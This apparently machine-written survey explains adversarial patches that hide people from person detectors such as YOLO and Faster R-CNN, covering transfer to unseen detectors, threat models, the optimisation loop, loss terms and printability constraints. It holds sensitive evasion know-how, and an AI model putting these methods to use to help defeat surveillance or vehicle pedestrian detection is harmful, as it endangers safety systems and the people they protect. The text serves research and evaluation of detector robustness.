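# Wearable adversarial patches optimised on one person detector and tested on detectors the attacker has not seen

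## Person detectors, adversarial patches and how success is scored

A person detector is a computer-vision model that takes a photograph or video frame and returns rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a label such as "person" and a confidence between 0 and 1. Surveillance systems, robots and self-driving cars use such models to find people. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern, confined to one region of the scene and optimised by computer to make a model err. Printed on a board or a shirt, the patch can stop the detector from returning a box for the person behind it.

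An attacker usually optimises the pattern using one detector's weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine its output. This model is called the known detector. The camera that the wearer later walks past may well run an unseen detector, which was not used in the optimisation. Transfer is the effect that a patch optimised on one detector has on another. It can't be assumed, because detectors use rather different methods to place a box around the same pedestrian.

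### One image through a detector

YOLOv2 is the second version of a family of object detectors called YOLO ("You Only Look Once"). According to *YOLO9000* (2016), the paper that introduced the model, the network reduces an image of 416 × 416 pixels to a grid of 13 × 13 cells and predicts five boxes at each cell. It therefore produces 845 candidate boxes whatever the image contains, even for a street photograph with one pedestrian. Each box has four numbers for its position and size, an objectness score (how likely the box is to contain any object) and a class score for each kind of object the model can recognise.

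The confidence that a candidate shows a person is a product. Redmon, Divvala and colleagues (2015), in *You Only Look Once*, set out the rule for the first YOLO:

confidence(person) = objectness × probability of "person", given that there is an object

A box with objectness 0.90 and a person score of 0.95 therefore gets a confidence of about 0.86. If either factor falls close to zero, the confidence does too, so an attacker can target either or both.

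Most of the 845 candidate boxes lie on road and sky and have confidences near zero. Several others lie on the pedestrian and differ slightly in position or size. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (Zhao, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes the two filters that remove the surplus boxes. The detector first discards every box below a fixed confidence threshold. It then runs non-maximum suppression (NMS), which removes overlapping boxes. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area that they cover together. IoU is 1 for identical boxes and 0 for boxes that do not touch. Whenever the IoU of two boxes exceeds a second threshold, NMS discards the one with the lower confidence. In the street photograph, one box around the pedestrian remains.

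People choose these thresholds, and their choice affects both a detector's score and its speed. When Zhao and colleagues raised the confidence threshold of a later model, YOLOv8, from 0.001 to 0.05, its score on COCO (a large public collection of labelled photographs) fell from 52.9 to 51.2, while the time spent on NMS fell by more than half. An operator who wants speed or fewer false alarms therefore has a reason to set the threshold high. A high threshold also helps the wearer of a patch, who only needs to reduce the detector's confidence to below the threshold, not to near zero.

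### Three families of detector

YOLO models are one-stage detectors, which produce boxes and their labels together in a single pass. The first YOLO produced 98 candidate boxes per image. YOLOv3 produces 10,647, because it uses three box shapes at every cell of three grids (52 × 52, 26 × 26 and 13 × 13). *YOLO* (2022), a study of YOLOv3, includes this number in its subtitle.

The scores have changed too. YOLO26, which Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Ultralytics YOLO26*, present, can produce 8,400 candidates for NMS to filter, and each holds only four box values and the class scores. There is no separate objectness score left to attack. By default the model uses a different output layer, which its developers trained to give one prediction per object. That layer returns at most 300 detections and needs no NMS. (Ultralytics, the company behind the model, has already posted a preview of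 a successor, YOLO27.)

Faster R-CNN is the standard two-stage detector. In *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015), the first stage is a region proposal network, which finds places that might contain an object. At every position on a coarse map of the image, it considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A 1000 × 600 pixel image has roughly 20,000 anchors. The first stage gives each one an objectness score but no class. NMS then cuts the proposals to about 2,000, and at test time the top 300 or so go to the second stage, which classifies each one and adjusts its edges. Because the first stage selects proposals by rank, lowering the objectness scores of a person's proposals does not necessarily keep them out of the second stage. In an uncluttered scene, there may be few other proposals that score higher.

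Transformer detectors drop both the anchors and NMS. *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first of them, DETR. DETR starts from a fixed set of learned inputs called object queries, 100 of them for COCO according to the review *Object Detection with Transformers* (2023). Each query yields either a box with a class or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs every real object with exactly one prediction and penalises the remaining predictions unless they are "no object", so the model learns to avoid duplicates. The queries also exchange information, and each can draw on the whole image.

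Zhao and colleagues' RT-DETR is a faster relative of DETR. It scores the features it extracts from the image and uses a fixed number of the highest-scoring ones to start its queries. A feature can score well on class but place the box badly, so training favours features whose class and location predictions are both reliable.

### Why every overlapping box has to go

An image classifier gives one answer for the whole picture, so an attacker only has to change that answer. A detector can propose several overlapping boxes for the same person, and a patch that hides the person must push all of them below the confidence threshold. Suppose three boxes overlap a pedestrian, with confidences of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.61, and the threshold is 0.50. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) would normally keep the 0.92 box and discard the 0.88 box as a duplicate. If a patch lowers the top box to 0.10, NMS keeps the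 0.88 box instead, and the detector still reports the pedestrian.

In symbols, let $O$ be the set of candidates that would count as finding the person, $s_i$ the confidence of candidate $i$ and $\tau$ the threshold. The person goes undetected only if

$$\max_{i \in O} s_i < \tau .$$

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019) write in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* that $O$ usually contains hundreds or thousands of boxes. These boxes differ in position, size and shape, so one small pattern has to act on all of them at once. Wu and colleagues also cite an earlier finding that Faster R-CNN and YOLOv2 still reliably recognised altered stop signs that had misled image classifiers.

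Detectors without NMS have far fewer final outputs, 100 for DETR or at most 300 for YOLO26, but this does not necessarily make them easier to attack. An attack still succeeds only if no output detects the person with a score above the threshold. If a patch suppresses the query that detected the person, another query could still detect them, and only tests can show how often this happens.

### From a toaster sticker to a cardboard board

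The adversarial patch began as an attack on classifiers. Earlier attacks mostly changed every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, instead replaced a region of the image with a conspicuous pattern. They optimised the pattern's average effect over many photographs, positions, sizes and rotations, a technique called expectation over transformation, so that one printed sticker would work in new scenes. In their demonstration, a classifier labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence, then "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was placed beside it.

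Later work on people repeats two features of that study. First, Brown and colleagues compared the sticker with an ordinary picture of a toaster, which did much worse, so the sticker did not work simply by depicting a toaster. Second, they optimised a patch on four classifiers and tested it on a fifth that was not used in the optimisation. It worked there too, but had to be fairly large. They also saw some transfer to a third-party phone app, but only when the patch filled a good part of the picture.

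They doubted that the trick would work on detectors. A classifier labels only the most salient thing in view, and the sticker exploited that. They expected a detector to report a toaster where the sticker was, with its other boxes unchanged. Hiding an object therefore required a different objective. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023) credits Liu and colleagues with an early step, a patch called DPatch that could sit anywhere in an image and make a detector miss everything else in it. It cut YOLO's accuracy from 65.70% to 0.02%, but it was only inserted digitally into image files. Other groups carried out physical attacks on stop signs, which are convenient targets because they all look alike.

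In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) were, as far as they knew, the first to try an adversarial patch attack on a class as varied as people, who differ in clothing, pose and build. They targeted YOLOv2 with a square patch, about 40 cm wide, that a person holds in front of the body. They pasted a trial pattern onto people in photographs of pedestrians, varied its angle, size, brightness and noise at random, and adjusted its pixels to lower the detector's scores.

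Thys and colleagues tried lowering the person score, the objectness score and the product of the two. Lowering objectness alone worked best. One patch optimised to lower the product came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one, much as Brown and colleagues had predicted. Thys and colleagues also filmed people holding a printed patch, and the detector often missed those who held it in the right place. They gave no success rate for this footage. They reported that their patches transferred poorly to completely different architectures such as Faster R-CNN, and left that problem to future work.

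### Attack success rate and average precision

Papers in this field score a patch in two main ways. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test images or frames in which the detector misses the person at a fixed confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall over all thresholds. Precision is the share of the detector's "person" boxes that contain a person, and recall is the share of the people present that the detector finds. A stronger attack raises the ASR and lowers the AP.

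An invented example shows how much the two can differ. Each of five images contains one person, and the table gives the detector's highest confidence for that person without and with a patch.

| Image | Without patch | With patch | Detected at 0.50? | Detected at 0.25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.62 | yes | yes |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.45 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.35 | no | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.28 | no | yes |
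| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | no | no |

Without the patch, the detector finds all five people at either threshold. With the patch, it misses four of them at a threshold of 0.50, for an ASR of 80%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25, with the same patch, images and detector, reduces the misses to one and the ASR to 20%.

Calculating AP requires the false alarms as well. Say the detector also puts one "person" box on a coat stand, with confidence 0.40, whether or not anyone wears the patch. Rank all the boxes by confidence, go down the list, and note the precision each time another person turns up. Without the patch the five people outrank the coat stand, precision is 1 throughout, and AP is 1. With the patch the coat stand moves up to third place, and

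$$\text{AP} = \tfrac{1}{5}\left(1 + 1 + \tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{4}{5} + \tfrac{5}{6}\right) \approx 0.88 .$$

Benchmarks differ in how they compute the average, and papers usually multiply the result by 100. The attack makes a detector with a fixed threshold of 0.50 miss four people out of five, but lowers its AP by only 12 points. AP depends on how the boxes rank by confidence, so a patch that lowers everyone's confidence but leaves most people above the false alarms has little effect on it.

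Neither number can replace the other, and Wu and colleagues report both. They note that ASR is easier to interpret, but someone has to choose its threshold by hand.

### Control patches

A board held in front of the chest hides part of a person from any detector, whatever is printed on it. Researchers measure this effect by repeating the test with a control patch of the same size that is grey, random or otherwise unoptimised.

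Thys and colleagues used a patch of random noise as a control and measured recall on their test photographs with the threshold at 0.4. Recall without a patch was 100% because they had taken the detector's own boxes as the correct answers. The noise patch reduced it to 87.14% and the best optimised patch to 26.46%, so covering the body accounts for about 13 of the 74 points lost, and the optimised pattern for the rest. The patch that lowered only the person score reduced recall to 77.58%, a loss of 22 points, but more than half of that loss also occurs with plain noise.

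Wu and colleagues tested several controls on YOLOv2, using COCO photographs of people. AP was 63.6 without a patch and 10.7 with the patch they had optimised on that detector. A grey patch gave 48.0, a random one 52.0, and a crop from a Georges Seurat painting, chosen because it looked like the optimised patch, gave 43.4. We can therefore credit the optimisation with 33 to 41 points of the drop, depending on the control. The choice of control hardly matters for a patch this strong, but it would for a weaker one. For example, if a patch optimised on another model took only 14 points off YOLOv2's AP, it would beat the random control, which took off 11.6, but not the grey one, which took off 15.6.

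## What the attacker knows and what counts as success

A control patch shows how much of a drop in one detector's score comes from the pattern itself. The drop's importance depends on which detector the camera runs and how much the attacker knew about it when making the patch. Security researchers state such assumptions in a threat model, which describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do.

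*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (Bagley, Meakin and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical threat model. The attacker wears a patch to evade the person detector of a surveillance system. Bagley and colleagues chose a patch because papers, posters and phones are common sights. The attacker doesn't need access to the camera's image files and only has to be in front of the camera. The patch has to work from many angles and distances, and wherever the wearer appears in the frame. The attacker has complete knowledge of one detector and optimises the patch against it, but Bagley and colleagues also expect the patch to work on detectors that the attacker does not know.

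The threat model doesn't specify whether the camera runs the detector the attacker knows or a different one. An attacker who knows the camera's detector doesn't need the patch to transfer, but otherwise the attack depends entirely on transfer.

### The transfer gap

Write $f_k$ for the known detector and $p$ for the patch. Let $A(x,p,t)$ be photograph $x$ with the patch placed on the person under viewing conditions $t$ (angle, distance, position, light). The loss $L$ is a number that falls as the detector becomes less confident that it sees a person. The attacker looks for the patch with the lowest average loss:

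$$p^{*} = \arg\min_{p}\ \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\big[\,L\big(f_k(A(x,p,t))\big)\,\big]$$

Only $f_k$ appears in this formula. The evaluator then takes the finished patch $p^{*}$ and runs it on a set $U$ of unseen detectors $f_u$, with the same photographs and viewing conditions. If $E(f,p)$ is the patch's effect on detector $f$, measured as AP with a control patch minus AP with the optimised one, the transfer gap is

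$$G = E(f_k,p^{*}) - \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} E(f_u,p^{*})$$

For attack success rate the subtraction inside $E$ runs the other way.

How well a patch appears to transfer can depend heavily on the baseline. Wu and colleagues optimised a patch on R50-FPN, a version of Faster R-CNN, and also tested it on YOLOv3. Compared with no patch, it lowered AP from 82.2 to 23.5 on R50-FPN and from 81.6 to 40.2 on YOLOv3, so the drop was about 17 points smaller on YOLOv3. But a plain grey patch lowered AP to 50.0 on R50-FPN and 65.6 on YOLOv3. The optimised patch lowered AP below those scores by 26.5 points on R50-FPN and 25.4 on YOLOv3, which is almost the same. Most of the apparent failure to transfer came from YOLOv3 being better at detecting people whose bodies are partly covered.

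The gap can also be negative. Compared with a grey patch, Wu and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch lowered AP by 37.3 points on YOLOv2 and by 47.5 points on YOLOv3, which started with a higher AP. A patch that has no effect on any detector has a gap of zero, so the gap means little without the effects used to calculate it.

### Two readings of the same experiment

Suppose a patch has an attack success rate of 90% on the known detector and an average of 20% on five unseen ones.

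Under the known-target reading, the camera runs the known detector. The 90% is the result that matters, and the 20% only describes what might happen if the operator changed models. An evaluator may conclude that a wearer can evade this detector, with these weights, under the test conditions. A large transfer gap does not weaken that conclusion, but the 90% does not support any claim about other cameras.

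If the training detector is a stand-in, the attacker does not know which detector the camera runs. The 90% then shows that the optimisation worked but is little evidence about the threat. Any claim about the camera has to rest on the results from the unseen detectors and on how closely those detectors resemble the one it runs. The 20% is an average over five unseen detectors, so it could mean that each misses the wearer in a fifth of the frames, or that one misses the wearer in every frame and the other four never do. The difference matters because a person walking past one camera faces only one detector.

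Bagley and colleagues' description of the attacker best fits the known-target reading, but in their conclusion they call the black-box setting more practical in the physical world. They report partial transfer to unseen detectors in digital tests, but write that their physical black-box results were "not good enough to be reported". Their published physical measurements therefore support claims only about the known detector.

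A single failure may also matter more to the attacker than an average success rate suggests. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) give the example of someone trying to cross an airport without being identified by its face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be unacceptable. They argue that an attacker cannot know in advance whether a particular example will transfer. To test this, they made 100,000 adversarial images of handwritten digits on one network and tried them on 100 others that differed only in their random starting weights. The rate of transfer varied much more across the whole set (standard deviation 0.18) than among alterations of the same digit (0.02). The choice of test images can therefore change the measured transfer between the same two models.

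I would apply the experiment's result to patches only with caution. Katzir and Elovici used a method that leaves each image very close to the point where the first network changes its answer, so the image may easily fail to fool a second network. A patch optimised to push scores as low as possible need not be so close to that point. Their point about the consequences of a failed attack applies to a spy, but less to someone who wears a patterned shirt as a protest and loses nothing if the camera detects them.

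### Degrees of knowledge

Between complete knowledge and none there are several kinds of attacker, and each calls for a different test.

| What the attacker has | How the attacker makes the patch | Which detectors test the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights of the camera's detector | Gradients from that detector | The same detector |
| Its architecture, family or training data, but not its weights | Gradients from a related detector | Separately trained detectors with the same relation |
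| Weights of several other detectors | Gradients from all of them together | Detectors outside that group |
| Answers from the camera's detector | Repeated queries | The queried detector, with the number of queries stated |
| No information about the camera | Gradients from a public detector | A varied set that the attacker never used |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) defines three levels of attacker knowledge in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the usual reference for these terms. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and hyperparameters (the settings chosen before training). A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge or none, but may be able to query the model. A gray-box attacker is anywhere between the two, such as one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

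By that definition, someone who downloads a detector's weights but has never seen its training photographs is a gray-box attacker. NIST's chapter on evasion, however, requires full knowledge of only the architecture and parameters, so the same person would be a white-box attacker. We use this narrower requirement because calculating the gradients for a patch requires the detector's weights but not the photographs its developers trained it on.

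An attacker who knows a detector's architecture but not its weights may do nearly as well as one who knows both, or much worse. Wu and colleagues retrained several detectors from scratch, which gave them the same architectures with different weights. Compared with a grey patch, their YOLOv2 patch took off 39.6 points on the retrained YOLOv2 and 37.3 on the original. Their YOLOv3 patch lost more than half its effect, falling from 47.8 points on the original YOLOv3 to 21.4 on the retrained one.

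Knowing only the target detector's family also helps the attacker. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of attacks on pedestrian detectors mounted on roadside infrastructure, a patch optimised on YOLOv5 had an attack success rate of 87.05% on YOLOv2, while patches optimised on YOLO models reached only 3.81% to 29.90% on Faster R-CNN. A patch optimised on D-DETR, a transformer detector, reached about 74% on YOLO models, but patches from YOLO models reached 16.19% to 61.90% on D-DETR. An attacker who has to guess the target would therefore benefit from knowing which stand-in detector produces the most transferable patches, as well as which family is most common.

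Knowledge of the training data is easier to overlook. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by the queries the attacker can make, the detail of the model's outputs, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's data. They point out that an attacker who uses a public model benefits from the data it was trained on, even without holding any of the images. If the target model was trained on the same data, the attacker gets a good match without having to collect any data.

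Many tests on unseen detectors change the architecture but not the training data. Wu and colleagues' standard models, for example, were all trained on COCO, though they also tested some models trained on Pascal VOC. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) list eight cases, according to whether attacker and defender match in data source, architecture and the balance of classes in the training set. In about 13,000 tests on image classifiers, each kind of mismatch weakened the attacks. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) holds class balance fixed, which leaves four cases: everything matches, only the architecture differs, only the data differ, or both differ. A camera maker that trains its own model on its own footage belongs in the last case, and a test among COCO models is weak evidence of how well a patch would work against that model. Alecci and colleagues add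 that a real attacker doesn't know which case applies, unless it is the white-box one.

An attacker unsure of the target can optimise against several known detectors at once. Wu and colleagues summed the losses from two or three models, but the resulting patches did not reliably beat a patch optimised on one well-chosen model. On R50-C4, a Faster R-CNN model outside all their groups, AP was 21.1 with the patch from YOLOv2 alone and between 19.7 and 21.1 with the group patches. Once a detector is added to the group, its score no longer counts as evidence of transfer.

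### Attacks by query

Some attackers can't inspect the camera's detector but can send it images and see its output. NIST divides their attacks into score-based attacks, which use the model's confidence, and decision-based attacks, which use only its final label.

Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper (2023), in *Patch of Invisibility*, built a score-based attack on person detectors. Their algorithm searches over short lists of numbers that an image generator turns into natural-looking pictures, such as a dog or a flower, rather than adjusting pixels directly. In each round it adds random noise to the current list in many different ways, makes a patch from each version and pastes it onto people in photographs. It then shifts the list towards the versions that lowered the detector's scores most. This approximates a gradient without access to the detector's weights.

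Lapid and colleagues allowed 110,000 queries for each attack, with 110 candidate patches in each of 1,000 rounds. Their algorithm scores each candidate on a dataset of photographs, so the number of images processed could be higher. By comparison, NIST notes that recent query attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

They compared their patches with two white-box attacks on five detectors, in digital tests only. These are the lowest AP scores that each approach reached:

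| Detector | No patch | Query-based patch | Better of the two white-box patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100.0 | 23.2 | 8.4 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93.0 | 16.3 | 11.3 |
| YOLOv5s | 94.0 | 28.6 | 25.6 |
| SSD-L | 72.4 | 37.2 | 35.9 |
| L-DETR | 95.4 | 57.3 | 85.9 |

Lapid and colleagues write that their attack beat the white-box methods on YOLOv5s and SSD-L, but each time they compare it with the weaker of the two white-box methods. The better white-box patch beat theirs on four of the five detectors. Their patch won by a large margin on the fifth, a transformer called L-DETR. They ran the white-box attacks with the original default settings but tried eight settings for their own, which may explain part of the difference. More access to a model also does not guarantee a stronger published attack. Suya and colleagues found that an attack given a classifier's top label and its confidence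 mostly did worse than an attack given the label alone.

How realistic a query attack is depends on where the attacker can query the detector. Lapid and colleagues acknowledge that their attack needs confidence scores, which many online services return. A passer-by cannot see a surveillance camera's scores, and cannot walk past it 110,000 times to test different patterns. An attacker who can buy the same camera and read its output at home is in a much better position, but would need a decision-based attack if the camera reports only boxes.

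### Labels that change meaning

Papers often use the same term for different things, so a reader who relies on the term can mistake a white-box result for a black-box one. Bagley and colleagues define the "victim model" as the detector that the attacker knows completely, but their results use that heading for all eight detectors they tested, seven of which the attacker does not know. Alecci and colleagues use "victim" for the defender's model, as opposed to the surrogate on which the attacker practises.

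The meaning of "black-box" varies just as much. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) uses the term for attackers who receive the detector's scores. Wu and colleagues use it to include tests on a retrained copy of the known detector, though NIST calls an attack gray-box when the attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters. Katzir and Elovici also call their attacker black-box when only the weights are secret.

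The attacker's knowledge is harder to determine for TriPatch. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed this patch to lower a detector's confidence, displace its boxes and disrupt non-maximum suppression at the same time. They state that the attacker is black-box, knowing nothing about the target's architecture, parameters or training data and seeing only its final detections. But they calculate all three losses from a detector's boxes and confidences, and they chose a smooth penalty for one loss so that gradient-based optimisation would work. The gradient from those outputs to the patch's pixels passes through the detector's weights, so whoever optimises the patch must have access to them.

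Under the heading "Trained on", Yan and colleagues list the eight detectors that supplied the gradients: seven YOLO versions and Faster R-CNN. Each patch was trained on one detector, so it is white-box for that detector and can count as a transfer test on the other seven. But when Yan and colleagues compare TriPatch with five earlier attacks, they use only the scores of patches tested on the detector they were trained on, which range from 0.89 on YOLOv2 to 28.40 on Faster R-CNN. This comparison is evidence of a strong white-box attack, but it doesn't test the black-box attacker they describe.

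The text and the table of their transfer results differ on which axis lists the tested detectors. The YOLOv2 patch cuts Faster R-CNN's score on the INRIA photographs of pedestrians to 1.15 according to the table's headings, but to 44.25 according to the text. The text is probably right, because if the headings were, the YOLOv2 patch would do better on every other detector than the patch optimised on that detector.

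The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are clearest when they describe the attacker's access to one particular model. Optimising a patch on YOLOv2 and testing it on Faster R-CNN involves white-box access to YOLOv2 but not to Faster R-CNN.

### Is a known detector realistic?

Wu and colleagues write that in most realistic situations an attacker has only black-box or gray-box knowledge, and Lapid and colleagues call the white-box assumption "usually untenable in the real world". When Alecci and colleagues tried to test large technology companies' models through public interfaces, they had no idea what data to train a surrogate on.

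The detector may be only one part of the system. The survey *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes pipelines that also track people from frame to frame, match identities over time and sometimes add a thermal camera. A patch that hides its wearer in one frame may achieve little if the tracker finds the person again. An attacker who has the detector's weights could therefore still misjudge whether the patch will work.

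The real evasion cases that NIST describes do not look much like patch research either. One man used wigs to get past a face recognition service. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 samples that it had marked uncertain and identified 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation.

White-box testing is useful because a defender can't safely assume that the attacker lacks the model's weights. NIST gives the worst-case attacker as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Weights can leak, and often they are already public because operators use the same public models as everyone else. An attacker who correctly guesses which public model is in use can get its weights without stealing them. Lapid and colleagues chose their five detectors partly because such models are common in products that run on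 small devices.

A failed transfer attack is also poor evidence that a secret model is safe. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) tested all 3,540 ordered pairs of 60 models that spot faked images. A model could resist attacks built on one source model and still be vulnerable to attacks built on another, and the study concludes that hiding a model's details does not establish robustness. These were not person detectors, but the same reasoning applies to them. If a patch optimised on one stand-in model fails, a different patch may still succeed.

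I think both sides are right about different decisions. An operator choosing a detector should test it white-box, since the operator already has the weights and would be harmed if they leaked. Those reasons don't apply to someone estimating how often a patterned shirt defeats the cameras on a street, who needs results from detectors that the shirt's designer never used.

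## Optimising a patch against the known detector

Anyone with a detector's weights can calculate how a small change to each pixel of a patch would affect the detector's scores. Thys and colleagues used such calculations to turn a square of random noise into a pattern that hides people from YOLOv2. Most later studies follow the same procedure, changing only parts such as the score they lower or the limits they put on the pattern.

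### One round of the loop

The procedure repeats five steps many times:

1. Run the known detector on training photographs to find the people in them.
2. Paste the current patch onto each person, with random changes to its angle, size, brightness, contrast and noise.
3. Run the detector on the altered photographs.
4. Combine the resulting scores into one number, the loss, which falls as the detector becomes less confident that it sees a person.
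5. Calculate how each pixel of the patch affects the loss, and change the pixels slightly so that the loss falls.

The detector's weights stay fixed throughout. Only the patch changes.

The attacker needs white-box access only for step 5. Let $p$ be the patch, $x$ the altered photograph, $s$ the detector's scores and $L$ the loss. The chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial s}\cdot\frac{\partial s}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial p}$$

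The attacker can work out $\partial L/\partial s$ from the loss and $\partial x/\partial p$ from the code that pastes the patch, but $\partial s/\partial x$ depends on the detector's weights.

The detector finds the people in step 1, so nobody has to label the photographs by hand. Thys and colleagues point out that an attacker could therefore use footage from the place where the camera hangs. They expected this to give a stronger patch for that scene but did not test it.

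Hu, Kung and colleagues, in *Naturalistic Physical Adversarial Patch for Object Detectors*, used an image generator, as Lapid and colleagues did, but used the detector's gradient to adjust the generator's input. The resulting patch is less conspicuous but weaker. It lowered AP on YOLOv2 to 12.06, while the patch by Thys and colleagues lowered it to 2.13 in the same test. Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, adjusted the pixels directly and added a loss term that favours similarity to a chosen picture. Without that term, AP on the known detector, YOLOv3-tiny, fell from 6.54 to 2.54.

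### Which scores the loss lowers

Thys and colleagues' loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{obj}} + \alpha L_{\text{nps}} + \beta L_{\text{tv}}$$

$L_{\text{obj}}$ is the highest objectness score in the image. The other two terms, weighted by $\alpha$ and $\beta$, keep the colours printable and the pattern smooth. Minimising the product of objectness and person score left recall at 39.31%, compared with 26.46% for minimising objectness alone. Thys and colleagues add that a patch optimised to lower the person score may come to look like another class, as theirs did with a teddy bear, which makes it less useful against a detector that wasn't trained on that class.

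Wu and colleagues used a sum over every candidate box instead of the maximum. If $S_i$ is the raw score of box $i$, their loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{obj}} = \sum_i \max(S_i + 1,\ 0)^2$$

A raw score can be any number, and a positive one means the detector classifies the box as containing a person or object. The gradients in the table show how strongly each loss pushes down the scores of four boxes with raw scores of 2.0, 0.5, −0.4 and −3.0.

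| Raw score | Part of Wu and colleagues' loss | Gradient of their loss | Gradient of a maximum-score loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 9.00 | 6.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 3.0 | 0 |
| −0.4 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0 |
| −3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The squared loss is 9 + 2.25 + 0.36 + 0 = 11.61. The box at −0.4 already counts as empty, but it still adds to the loss until its score falls to −1, which provides a safety margin. The box at −3.0 adds nothing, because lowering its score further would use some of the patch's limited capacity for no benefit.

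A maximum-score loss depends only on the box with the highest score, 2.0. The next box affects the loss only after that score has fallen below 0.5, and by then the changes to the patch may have raised some other score. In a photograph of three people, the loss also acts on only one of them at a time. Its advantage is that it matches the condition for a miss, since a person goes undetected only when their highest score is below the threshold.

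A patch hides a person only if every score for that person falls below the detection threshold, which a low average does not guarantee. Guesmi and colleagues averaged the product of objectness and person score over the detected objects. At a threshold of 0.50, a detector finds a person with scores of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 but misses one with three scores of 0.45, even though the first set has the lower average, 0.37.

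### Moving the boxes as well

A detector outputs a box and a confidence score for each person, so some attacks try to displace the box as well as lower the score. TriPatch, by Yan and colleagues, adds two terms to the average confidence in its loss. One multiplies each candidate box's confidence by its overlap (IoU) with the person's true box, so the loss falls if the candidate moves away or loses confidence. The other acts on pairs of high-scoring candidates and is meant to disrupt non-maximum suppression (NMS).

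According to Yan and colleagues, the NMS term encourages boxes to spread out or to overlap so much that they suppress each other. These are opposite effects, and the formula rewards only the spreading. For a pair of boxes with confidences $c_i$ and $c_j$, the term is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,\text{IoU} - \tau}\right) c_i c_j$$

where $\tau$ is the overlap at which NMS discards a box, typically 0.5. Suppose the confidences are 0.9 and 0.8. An IoU of 0.7 gives a loss of 0.57, and NMS removes one of the boxes. An IoU of 0.3 gives a lower loss, 0.43, but NMS keeps both. Halving the two confidences at an IoU of 0.7 lowers the loss much further, to 0.14. The term may therefore work mainly as another way to lower confidence. Yan and colleagues did find that removing any one of the three terms weakened the attack on YOLOv5, but that does not show which mechanism was responsible.

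Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried lowering the overlap alone in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*. This failed even on a single image, where the IoU fell to around 0.6 but the detector stayed confident enough to report the person. They also argue that lowering scores alone is not enough, because a smaller box may survive on the person's upper body. AP counts that box as a miss plus a false alarm, although a self-driving car would still brake.

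Cao and colleagues used a loss that multiplies objectness, person score and overlap. They compared it with *T-SEA* (2022), an attack that lowers objectness and adds measures to improve transfer. They measured both AP and the share of images in which at least one person had no box touching them. With YOLOv2 as the known detector, switching from T-SEA to their attack lowered AP from 20.71 to 12.83 and raised this share from 67% to 71%. With YOLOv3-tiny, AP fell from 10.83 to 3.21, but the share also fell, from 80% to 75%, so their patch was weaker by this stricter measure. They also changed how they prepared the training images, so the loss may not explain the whole difference.

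### Smooth patterns and printable colours

Without other limits, the optimisation can produce a speckled pattern that a printer or camera can't reproduce. Total variation (TV) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

$$L_{\text{tv}} = \sum \sqrt{h^2 + v^2}$$

Here $h$ is the difference between a pixel and its right-hand neighbour, $v$ is the difference between the pixel and the one below it, and the sum runs over every pixel that has both neighbours.

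A 4 × 4 pixel patch that alternates black (0) and white (1) like a chessboard has a total variation of 12.7, while one with a black left half and a white right half has a total variation of 3. A loss that includes this term therefore favours large areas of one colour over fine texture.

Wu and colleagues give another reason for including the smoothness term. Their code shrinks the patch when pasting it onto a person, so it rarely uses some of the pixels. Without the smoothness term, those pixels would get almost no gradient and keep their random starting colours. The term pushes their colours closer to those of neighbouring pixels.

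The printability term, $L_{\text{nps}}$, adds up the distance from each pixel's colour to the nearest colour in a list of printable colours. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, found this term hard to weight, and abrupt changes in its value also make optimisation difficult. They instead measured how digital colours came out on a printed shirt, fitted a formula to the results, and applied it to the patch before each run of the detector.

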